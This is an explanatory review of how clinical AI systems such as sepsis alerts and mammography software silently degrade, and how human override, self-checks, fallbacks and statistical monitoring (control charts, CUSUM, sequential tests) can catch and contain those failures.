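# Human override, self-validation and fallback as safeguards for clinical AI

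## How clinical AI fails and what the three safeguards do

Clinical AI is software that makes predictions or diagnoses, or that recommends or controls treatment. Hospitals use it to read scans and to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some patients wear insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically. A system that performed well when a hospital accepted it can perform worse later, sometimes for years before anyone notices. Three safeguards are meant to limit the harm. Override is a person's decision to reject, change or stop what the system recommends or does. In self-validation, the system automatically checks its inputs, its parts or the reliability of its output. Fallback is the care, often manual, that takover when the system stops or someone stops it.

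*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a small fault that lasted more than three years at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The fault affected an alert that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that commonly upsets the thyroid, for at least a year and had gone a year without a test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule, which still looked for code 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have fired in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 one of the investigators tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not fire.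 Staff repaired it the next day. The team estimated that 9,774 alerts had failed to fire, though the number of patients affected was probably smaller because one patient can trigger several alerts.

### Wrong answers, falling performance and outages

A clinical AI system can be wrong about one patient while it works normally for the rest. Guan, Bates and Zhou point out in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) that one extreme laboratory value or unreadable image may be enough, because an input far outside the training data can produce a confident but wrong prediction. A fall in performance affects many patients. It can happen abruptly, for example when a laboratory changes its test, or so gradually that no single week looks unusual. In an outage, the system produces no output. This disrupts care badly, but staff usually know at once that they need another way of working.

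A silent failure is wrong output that looks normal and raises no alarm. The amiodarone fault was silent because a record with a missing reminder looks just like the record of a patient who needs none. By contrast, after a software upgrade at the same hospital, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with suggestions to order mammograms and Pap smears, and users complained immediately. No complaints exposed the fault when a reminder about lead tests for two-year-olds stopped for 850 days. Somebody had apparently added conditions on gender and smoking status to the rule by mistake and left them blank, which kept it from firing. Wright and colleagues found the fault only because the amiodarone case had prompted them to plot the firing rates of all 201 active alerts.

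Clinical software can fail even when nobody has edited it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an alert for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. The paper traces the alert's failure to varenicline, a quitting aid that US regulators also approved in 2021 as a nasal spray for dry eyes. The alert listed drugs by ingredient, so it counted smokers who used the spray as already being treated for smoking.

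It is hard to say how common such faults are. In a survey by Wright's team, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction, but the sample was small and unrepresentative, and the survey concerned decision support in general. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a more recent survey of 124 hospital quality and safety leaders by ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit. Within the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure. Surveys count only the errors that somebody recognised, so the true figures may well be higher.

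### Measuring a fall

Baseline performance is the accuracy or error rate that a hospital or developer measured when the system came into use. Guan and colleagues express the comparison with later results as an inequality. A model f has degraded at time t if

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ

where m is a measure of accuracy, D_t the recent cases, D_val the cases behind the baseline, and δ the drop that the hospital will tolerate. This needs cases with known outcomes, which may arrive months late or never. Without them a monitor can still compare the system's recent outputs with its earlier ones, but a change there may only mean that different patients have come through the door.

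The choice of m matters a good deal. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the system flags, specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, and positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a system flags 80 of them along with 90 of the other 900, its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 90%, and its positive predictive value is 80 out of 170, or 47%. If only 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 16 sick patients and 98 healthy ones, so only 14% of its flags are right. A nurse who answers those alerts would think the system had got much worse, although its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

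AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a model's performance across all possible alarm thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, it can miss a serious fault. If every risk estimate drops by half, the AUC stays the same, but a patient whose score falls from 30% to 15% no longer triggers an alarm set at 20%. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, is a separate property. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which ranking performance held steady over nine years while calibration drifted.

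### Dataset shift

Many of these falls come from dataset shift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes current data differ from the data used to develop the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists causes ranging from new scanners and diagnostic codes to hospital mergers. Some causes are easy to overlook. A routine update to the record software can change what a variable means, which is the amiodarone problem in a machine-learned model. After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests.

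Guan and colleagues sort the possibilities by which probability changes. Write X for the inputs, such as test results, and Y for the diagnosis.

- In covariate shift P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays put, as when a model built on elderly patients meets younger ones with the same disease logic.
- In label shift P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) does not. An outbreak does this, and so did the rarer sepsis in the example above.
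- In concept shift P(Y | X) itself changes, for instance because a new guideline gives the same findings a different diagnosis.

If the only change is how common a disease is, recalibrating the risk estimates may be enough. After concept shift, a relationship the model learned no longer holds, so the model has to be retrained or redesigned.

Accuracy can fall substantially on external data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on such data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 or more in AUC. In a 2019 competition on skin images, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average hit rate across diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set closer to the variety seen in clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from the training data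 were especially hard. For those, it would be safer for the system to abstain, which means declining to give a result for a case it cannot classify.

Retraining a clinical model on fresh data can make it worse, because a system that works changes the data it later learns from. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment succeeds, the records will include people with alarming signs who came to no harm. A model retrained on those records learns to give the signs less weight. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. In another scenario, a model that predicted deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because a second model, for kidney injury, had been in use. These figures are simulated, and real hospitals follow predictions less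 consistently than simulated ones do. Still, they are a reason to check an updated model against the baseline before assuming that the update has fixed it.

### Detection, handover and substitution

A safeguard prevents harm only if someone or something detects the fault, control passes elsewhere in time, and whatever takes over does the job properly. Self-validation mostly helps with detection. Override can cover both detection and handover, since the clinician who doubts a recommendation is often the one who can refuse it. Fallback provides the substitute. Triggers link the three safeguards. A trigger is a measured condition that starts a review, a handover to a person, or a shutdown.

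A simple formula shows how the links combine. Let e be the number of errors, d the share detected, h the share of detected errors handed over in time, and m the share of those that the substitute then handles correctly. The safeguards put right e·d·h·m errors, so the number that remains is

e(1 − d·h·m)

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, with d = 0.8, h = 0.9 and m = 0.95. The product of the three shares is 0.684, so about 16 errors remain, nearly a third of the total, even though each share is at least 0.8. Ten of these were never detected, four were detected too late, and the substitute mishandled about two. Perfect handling after handover would reduce the remainder only to 14, whereas perfect detection would reduce it to about 7. The remainder cannot fall below e(1 − d), however high h and m are, and d is close to zero in a silent failure. Automation bias,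 the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, lowers d wherever a person is responsible for detection.

Detection alone does not help much either. Another alert at Brigham and Women's began recommending antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients who were already taking them. Users reported the fault almost at once, but it lasted 19 days and produced about 69,600 extra alerts because the teams struggled to trace it to an outside drug-classification service that had malfunctioned after a reboot.

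The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the check that catches 40 of the 50 errors also stops 10% of the 950 correct answers. That makes 95 needless handovers, each of which takes someone's time, and means that fewer than a third of all handovers concern a real error. If the substitute gets 5% of those 95 cases wrong, it adds nearly five errors that the system would not have made, and the total rises from 16 to about 21. A stricter check raises both d and the number of false alarms, and past some point it does more harm than good. The shares also depend on one another in practice. For example, an outage that sends every case to the same few clinicians will lower both h and m.

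### What takes over

In *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, Khashu (2026) recommends that a system whose performance degrades should switch to a safe mode that preserves human control, and should make its failure visible. The paper is conceptual and tests nothing, but the recommendation is sensible for software that only advises. If such software stops and the clinician knows it has, she decides as she would have without it. Stopping is riskier when a machine is delivering treatment. An insulin pump that halts because a self-test wrongly reports a fault withholds a drug the patient needs.

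So the designer has to choose what happens next. A person can take over, which allows judgement but requires someone with the time and skill. The system can instead switch to a simpler rule, such as a fixed schedule, or to the last version of the model that worked. Or it can apply a default, an action chosen in advance for cases where it has no usable information.

Oralytics, a phone app paired with a sensor-equipped electric toothbrush, used both a simpler rule and a default. Its algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt encouraging good brushing, and it learned from the results. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its use with 79 participants from September 2023 to July 2024. Each morning the software made a new schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. If the new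 schedule failed to reach the phone, the app followed the old one. This happened on four days when the service was down and affected 23 or 24 people each time. If the software could not read the data it needed to build a schedule, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. This happened on three dates and affected seven schedules in all. As a further fallback, the software stored malformed or incomplete data but did not learn from them.

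Random choice was defensible in the Oralytics trial because either option was acceptable for any participant on any day, and the worst likely result was a useless reminder or a missed one. Choosing with a known probability also kept the trial data fit for analysis. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, add that without a prepared fallback, staff would have improvised, perhaps differently each time and without a record. None of this reasoning applies to insulin doses. The case for the Oralytics fallbacks also rests on prompts continuing to arrive, which is weaker evidence than showing that people brushed as well on fallback days as on others.

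The automatic checks missed problems too. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oralytics staff noticed that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly, but the controller that passed its schedules to the phones had not waited long enough to collect them all, and had sent some people blank ones.

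A sister trial, MiWaves, exposed a weakness in the fallback itself. Its app aimed to help young adults cut down on cannabis. If the algorithm could not decide whether to send a prompt, the controller was supposed to choose at random. But both programs shared one machine's memory. When memory ran short, the algorithm crashed and the controller malfunctioned, so the fallback was unavailable when it was needed. The team added memory and an automatic warning for high memory use, which went off once more before the trial ended. Ghosh and colleagues now recommend isolating such components and giving each dedicated resources.

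## The Epic Sepsis Model and the alerts that Michigan paused in 2020

In April 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital paused an alert that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, after nurses reported that it went off too often. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model. Later research showed that it had performed poorly at Michigan well before the pandemic.

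### From score to alert

The model draws on about 50 items in a patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and past hospital visits, according to an Epic nursing director in Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The first version was a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each item x by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

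p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The penalty discourages large weights during training, so the model depends less on chance patterns. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The software recalculates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee on clinical AI, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

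Each hospital decides which score triggers an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, and that a Michigan committee chose six. Taken literally, a score of six means that 94 of 100 patients with that score will not develop sepsis in the next six hours. A threshold that low produces many false alarms even if the model's estimates are exact.

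The hospital also decides who gets the alerts. On Michigan's wards nurses saw them, while MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, sent them to a team of emergency physicians and pharmacists. The alert is only a prompt to look at the patient and consider tests, antibiotics or fluids. A nurse or doctor can override it just by carrying on as before.

### The nurses' reports and the pause

Michigan had licensed the model although nobody had independently tested its accuracy, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hospitals could easily adopt the model because it came with record software they already had.

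After Covid-19 patients began to arrive, Michigan's nurses reported that alerts had risen to a level that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". Such a rise can cause alert fatigue, in which people who receive many useless warnings begin to ignore them, including the ones that matter. In MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician, describes a patient with a lung disease at his own hospital. Because the patient was breathless and had a fast heartbeat, the model alerted staff to possible sepsis two or three times a day, and each alert left the nurses wondering whether they were failing him. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

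Michigan's committee on clinical AI stopped the alerts between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which Singh co-wrote, attributes the pause to "spurious alerting" caused by dataset shift. The pandemic had filled the wards with people whose fevers came from a virus, so fever was a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis than before, which would be concept shift. The software kept calculating scores in the background, and Kamran and colleagues later analysed the scores through December 2020.

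### More alerts from fewer patients

Data from four health systems, including Michigan's, matched the nurses' impression. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected scores from these systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of their first Covid-19 case, used an alert threshold of six at every hospital, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

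| Week relative to first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose by a factor of about 2.2 (1.43/0.65). The increase was fairly consistent at larger hospitals and much more mixed at smaller ones.

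This count cannot show whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the patients least likely to trigger an alert. If none of those missing patients would have triggered one, the original 953 alerts, spread over the 6,634 patients who remained, would come to 14% of patients instead of 9%, with no change in the model or in anybody's health. But the total number of alerts also rose, so the patients in the hospital must have been triggering more alerts than before. Many of them were very ill. More than a quarter of people hospitalized with Covid-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The investigators did not evaluate accuracy, which would have required checking how many flagged patients had sepsis before and after the change.

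Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that weakens the case for a fall in accuracy. In that work, the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly. This evidence is not conclusive either, because the model's calibration may still have drifted.

Even so, the committee had good reason to stop the alerts. Even a correct alert takes a nurse's time, and nurses had little to spare in April 2020. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so an accurate warning about a Covid-19 patient could have prompted the wrong treatment.

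### A weak model before the pandemic

In June 2021 a Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures. At a threshold of six, it flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case.

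For a hospital, it matters more whether the model catches patients its doctors would miss. The team counted a patient as treated in time if antibiotics began before sepsis or within three hours of it. The model flagged 183 patients who did not get antibiotics in time. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% did get them in time, which leaves about 680 whom the model missed and clinicians treated late. Clinicians therefore treated roughly 870 patients late in total. The model would have flagged about a fifth of them, and one in 38 of its flags would have been for such a patient.

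Epic disputed the conclusions in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that the 183 were such patients. It also said that the threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The first point is fair but limited. The threshold argument is less convincing, because AUC covers every possible threshold, and a higher one would have missed more than the two thirds of cases already missed.

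Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and of Medicare. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. Billing practice varies between hospitals, and a model trained to predict when clinicians recognise sepsis may not find the cases they overlook.

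Results were better at MetroHealth, which randomly assigned emergency patients to ordinary care or to care with the model's warnings displayed. Septic patients in the second group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner. The warnings went to a team with a planned response, so the trial tested the team and the model together. The results suggest that a mediocre score can still be useful if the right people have time to act on it.

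### Predictions made before clinicians had acted

Kamran and colleagues examined how much of the model's apparent performance came from the clinicians. For each of 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they took the highest score recorded up to each of three cutoff points.

The model's AUC was 0.87 when the analysis included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when it included only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. A third analysis also excluded every score that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In that analysis, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the model flagged only one in five patients who went on to develop sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician placed one of those orders before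 the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included medication orders, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed an antibiotic could raise the score that was supposed to alert her.

The drop could also have occurred because the record holds less information early in a stay, which would make any model do worse. To check this, the team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, suggests that the lack of early information, or the greater difficulty of early prediction, explains a good part of the Epic model's drop, and that reliance on clinicians' orders explains some of the rest.

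### Version 2

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

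*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data. For each system, the researchers chose the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value |
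|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site, where version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the team used only scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis. But a threshold that suits one hospital can miss many cases at another, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's. The model did best where more patients arrived already septic, and worst at the two large referral centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. It also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. For that reason the analysis left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the figures describe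 only the patients the model could score.

The model still raises many false alarms, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The investigators advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, to use nurse checks or team huddles to sort true alerts from false ones, and to silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first. They note that silencing reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

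Silencing repeat alerts may do harm. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 in the background on 31,951 hospitalizations in and around Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged prediction by prediction, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When the team simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppressed a later correct alert. The team tested the standard version without local adjustment, so an adjusted one may be affected less, but a hospital should still test the silencing rule along with the model.

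### The pause as a safeguard

Michigan paused the alerts after nurses noticed there were too many and a committee with the authority to act received their reports. No published account mentions a measured limit on alerts that the hospital had set in advance. The process worked within a month, but it depended on the fault causing extra work that staff would notice. The missed cases, which were far more numerous, gave staff nothing to complain about. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) attributes this to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time, which doesn't let them judge how a model performs across a population.

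Automatic monitoring of alerts per patient could have prompted an investigation sooner, though it would not have revealed the cause. Two weeks after the first Covid-19 case, total alerts across the 24 hospitals were only 9% above their earlier level, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 15%. The Epic model also could not decline to make predictions for unfamiliar patients, as the later sepsis model COMPOSER can.

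Comparing accuracy with a baseline would have helped less. Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83 used a different definition of sepsis, and Michigan had no published figure of its own until 2021. Even if Michigan had known the true value of 0.63, it might have found no decline, since Kamran and colleagues got 0.62 for a period that included most of 2020. The two sets of patients overlap and the criteria differ slightly, so this is only weak evidence. A check for decline will pass a model that was poor from the start, so a hospital also needs a minimum standard for the model before its alerts go live.

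Neither the letter that Singh co-wrote nor the 24-hospital study describes what replaced the alerts, or reports whether patients with sepsis received antibiotics later or died more often during the pause. Presumably nurses and doctors relied on their own judgement. Pre-pandemic figures, from hospitalizations in which the alerts could not go off, give a rough idea of what was lost. The model would have given a potentially useful warning for 183 of 2,552 sepsis patients, or 7%. Losing those warnings seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of removing flags from 18% of hospitalizations, though overstretched staff in April 2020 may have needed more help than usual. Going back to an older automatic rule would have done little to relieve them. One such rule checks for signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, and a doctor at a St. Louis hospital told Aquino that nearly every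 patient who came in had triggered it.

Michigan later turned the alerts back on, and version 1 was still generating them in November 2024, when the hospital moved to version 2. By then, Michigan researchers had published the AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.47. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, side by side, before either sent alerts, but they could not because the four health systems had come to depend on the alerts for clinical care.

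## Breast-screening software and the detection of falling performance

Between 2016 and 2019 the breast-screening service in north-east Scotland upgraded the software on four of its five X-ray machines. The people who read the images performed as well after the upgrade as before. Researchers in Aberdeen later ran the same version of a commercial AI program on stored images from both periods, and found that it would have called back about three times as many women for further tests after the upgrade.

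The program was Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. It takes the four standard mammograms (breast X-rays) from a screening visit, two of each breast, and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a set threshold, Mia recommends recalling the woman for further tests. In British screening, two people read each set of images, and a third settles disagreements.

### The Aberdeen test

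The 2023 study covered 55,916 women who attended routine screening over three years. Kheiron ran Mia without knowing which women had cancer, and university data scientists compared the scores with the medical records. The work was retrospective, so no woman's care depended on it. All five machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia's training and testing had included other Hologic equipment, but nobody had evaluated it on this model.

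At the threshold Kheiron had fixed in advance, 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Mia would have detected 438 of the 450 cancers found at screening, but a test that recalls nearly half of healthy women is of little use.

The researchers then gave Kheiron 16,204 screens from the service, and the company chose a local threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped on four machines, at different dates. The image files recorded the software that had produced them, and each jump coincided with that machine's move from version 1.7 to 1.8.

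| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

No single threshold suited both versions, so Kheiron set one for each, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. To set the second, it needed images from 35 more women with cancer, because the first batch included so few of these women from after the upgrade. The team then tested the new thresholds on 45,444 screens it had not used to set them.

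| | Recall rate | Cancers caught, out of 303 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, new thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

The reset removed about 16,000 recalls, but Mia would have missed 21 more cancers. It would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, and more than the 9% that British standards accept, so it made more sense as one of two readers than on its own. It would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

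This was one product at one service, but Google's mammography program also had trouble with the same machine, the Selenia Dimensions. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the program on the mammograms of 115,973 British women. Its recall rate was 10.9% on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on an older Hologic model. Most research on screening AI could not have revealed this difference because most studies test an algorithm at one site on a single device, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*.

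### Choosing a baseline and monitoring the inputs

To catch such a change, a hospital first needs a baseline from its own patients and machines. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends measuring accuracy on the local population before use and watching for drift afterwards. Aberdeen would have needed a separate baseline for each machine and software version. Such preparation seems rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

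With a baseline in place, the hospital can monitor what goes into the program, what comes out, and how often the output proves right. Inputs are the quickest to check. A log of the software version in each image file would have exposed the Aberdeen upgrade on the first day, with no statistics at all. For changes that leave no such label, a monitor can compare the images themselves, for example their brightness. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of several that Dolin and colleagues list, draws the cumulative distribution of a measurement for old and new images and finds the largest gap between the two curves:

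D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

With 10,000 images in each group, a gap of about 0.02 is already statistically significant at the 5% level. A difference that small may not matter, so a large service that relies on this test will get many warnings about harmless changes.

The monitor should also count the images that reach the AI. In 2023 the same Aberdeen service tried Mia on current patients, and *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never reached the AI. An old coding error had ended the session whenever the person taking the mammograms was inactive for 30 minutes. A chart of the AI's recall rate would have looked normal, because these women were missing from both the number recalled and the total screened by the AI.

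### Input drift and performance loss

Dolin and colleagues argue that a change in the data and a loss of accuracy require separate statistical tests. The first checks whether old and new data come from the same distribution. The second compares accuracy with the baseline, allowing for chance variation.

Input drift and falling performance can each occur without the other. The upgraded machines in Aberdeen produced different images, yet the human readers' accuracy held up. Performance can also fall while the images stay the same, for example if somebody enters the wrong threshold or the vendor releases a new version of the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that new versions are released regularly. A monitor that checks only the images would not detect either change.

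Whether performance has fallen also depends on the measure. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program on current patients, its AUC was 0.98, the same as on older images, but its recall rate rose well above target. The program still ranked women as well as before, but its threshold for recall was now too low.

### A control chart for recalls

Recall rates are available within days, which makes them the obvious output to monitor. A control chart plots the rate each week and marks the range that chance alone would normally produce. If a service recalls a share p of the women and reads n sets of images a week, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is

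√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points. Three standard deviations above 5% is about 7.1%, so the chart signals when the program recalls 71 or more women in a week instead of the usual 50. The lower limit, about 2.9%, deserves as much attention as the upper one because staff are unlikely to complain about too few recalls, just as Michigan's nurses were unlikely to complain about missed cases.

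A chart like this would easily have detected the rise in recalls after the Aberdeen upgrade. If Mia's baseline is taken as 11%, near the middle of its range on version 1.7, the upper limit for a month with 332 readings is 16.2%. Even in the post-upgrade month with the lowest recall rate, Mia recalled 79 of 332 women, or 23.8%.

Real recall rates vary more than the formula assumes because the mix of women attending changes from week to week. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the first human reader recalled 11.8% of women at their first screening, when there are no earlier images for comparison, and about 4.5% of the others (calculated by subtraction). If women at their first screening made up 40% of one week's attenders instead of the usual 14%, the expected human recall rate would be 7.4%, and the chart would signal a problem when there was none. Separate charts for first and later screens avoid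 this.

### Slow drift and repeated false alarms

The weekly chart is poor at finding small changes. If the true recall rate rises from 5% to 6%, each week has only about a one in twelve chance of passing the 7.1% limit, so the signal takes about 12 weeks on average. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it carries evidence over from one week to the next:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 5.5)

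Here x_t is the recall rate in week t, in per cent, and 5.5 lies halfway between the normal rate and the rate the service wants to detect. The sum tends to fall back to zero when the recall rate is 5%. If the rate stays at 6%, the sum grows by half a point a week and passes a limit of 2 in the fifth week.

Such slow declines do occur in hospital data. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, in which four models that predicted deaths in hospital remained useful for more than a year after training and then gradually got worse.

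More charts and more frequent checks bring more false alarms. One weekly chart with only the upper limit gives a false alarm about once in eight years. Fifty such charts, for different machines, age groups and measurements, would give about six a year. If a team runs an independent formal test every week at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Investigating these alarms puts staff at risk of alert fatigue.

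A sequential test lets staff check the results after every reading without raising the risk of a false alarm. To test whether the recall rate has risen from 5% to 6%, they start a tally at 1. They multiply it by 0.06/0.05 (1.2) for each woman recalled and by 0.94/0.95 (about 0.989) for each woman not recalled. If the rate is still 5% and the readings are independent, the chance that the tally will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20. If the rate is 6% from the start, the tally reaches 20 after about 3,000 readings on average, or three weeks. But if the rate rises only after a long period at 5%, the tally will have shrunk almost to nothing and will take far too long to recover. The CUSUM avoids this because it never falls below zero, though for the same reason it is certain to give a false alarm eventually. The CUSUM is probably the better choice for a hospital that expects to use a program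 for years.

### Why missed cancers take years to show

Missed cancers barely affect the recall rate. Suppose a program screens 1,000 women a week, of whom 8 have cancer, and recalls 50. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it detects an average of 6.4 cancers a week instead of 7.2, and weekly recalls fall to about 49.

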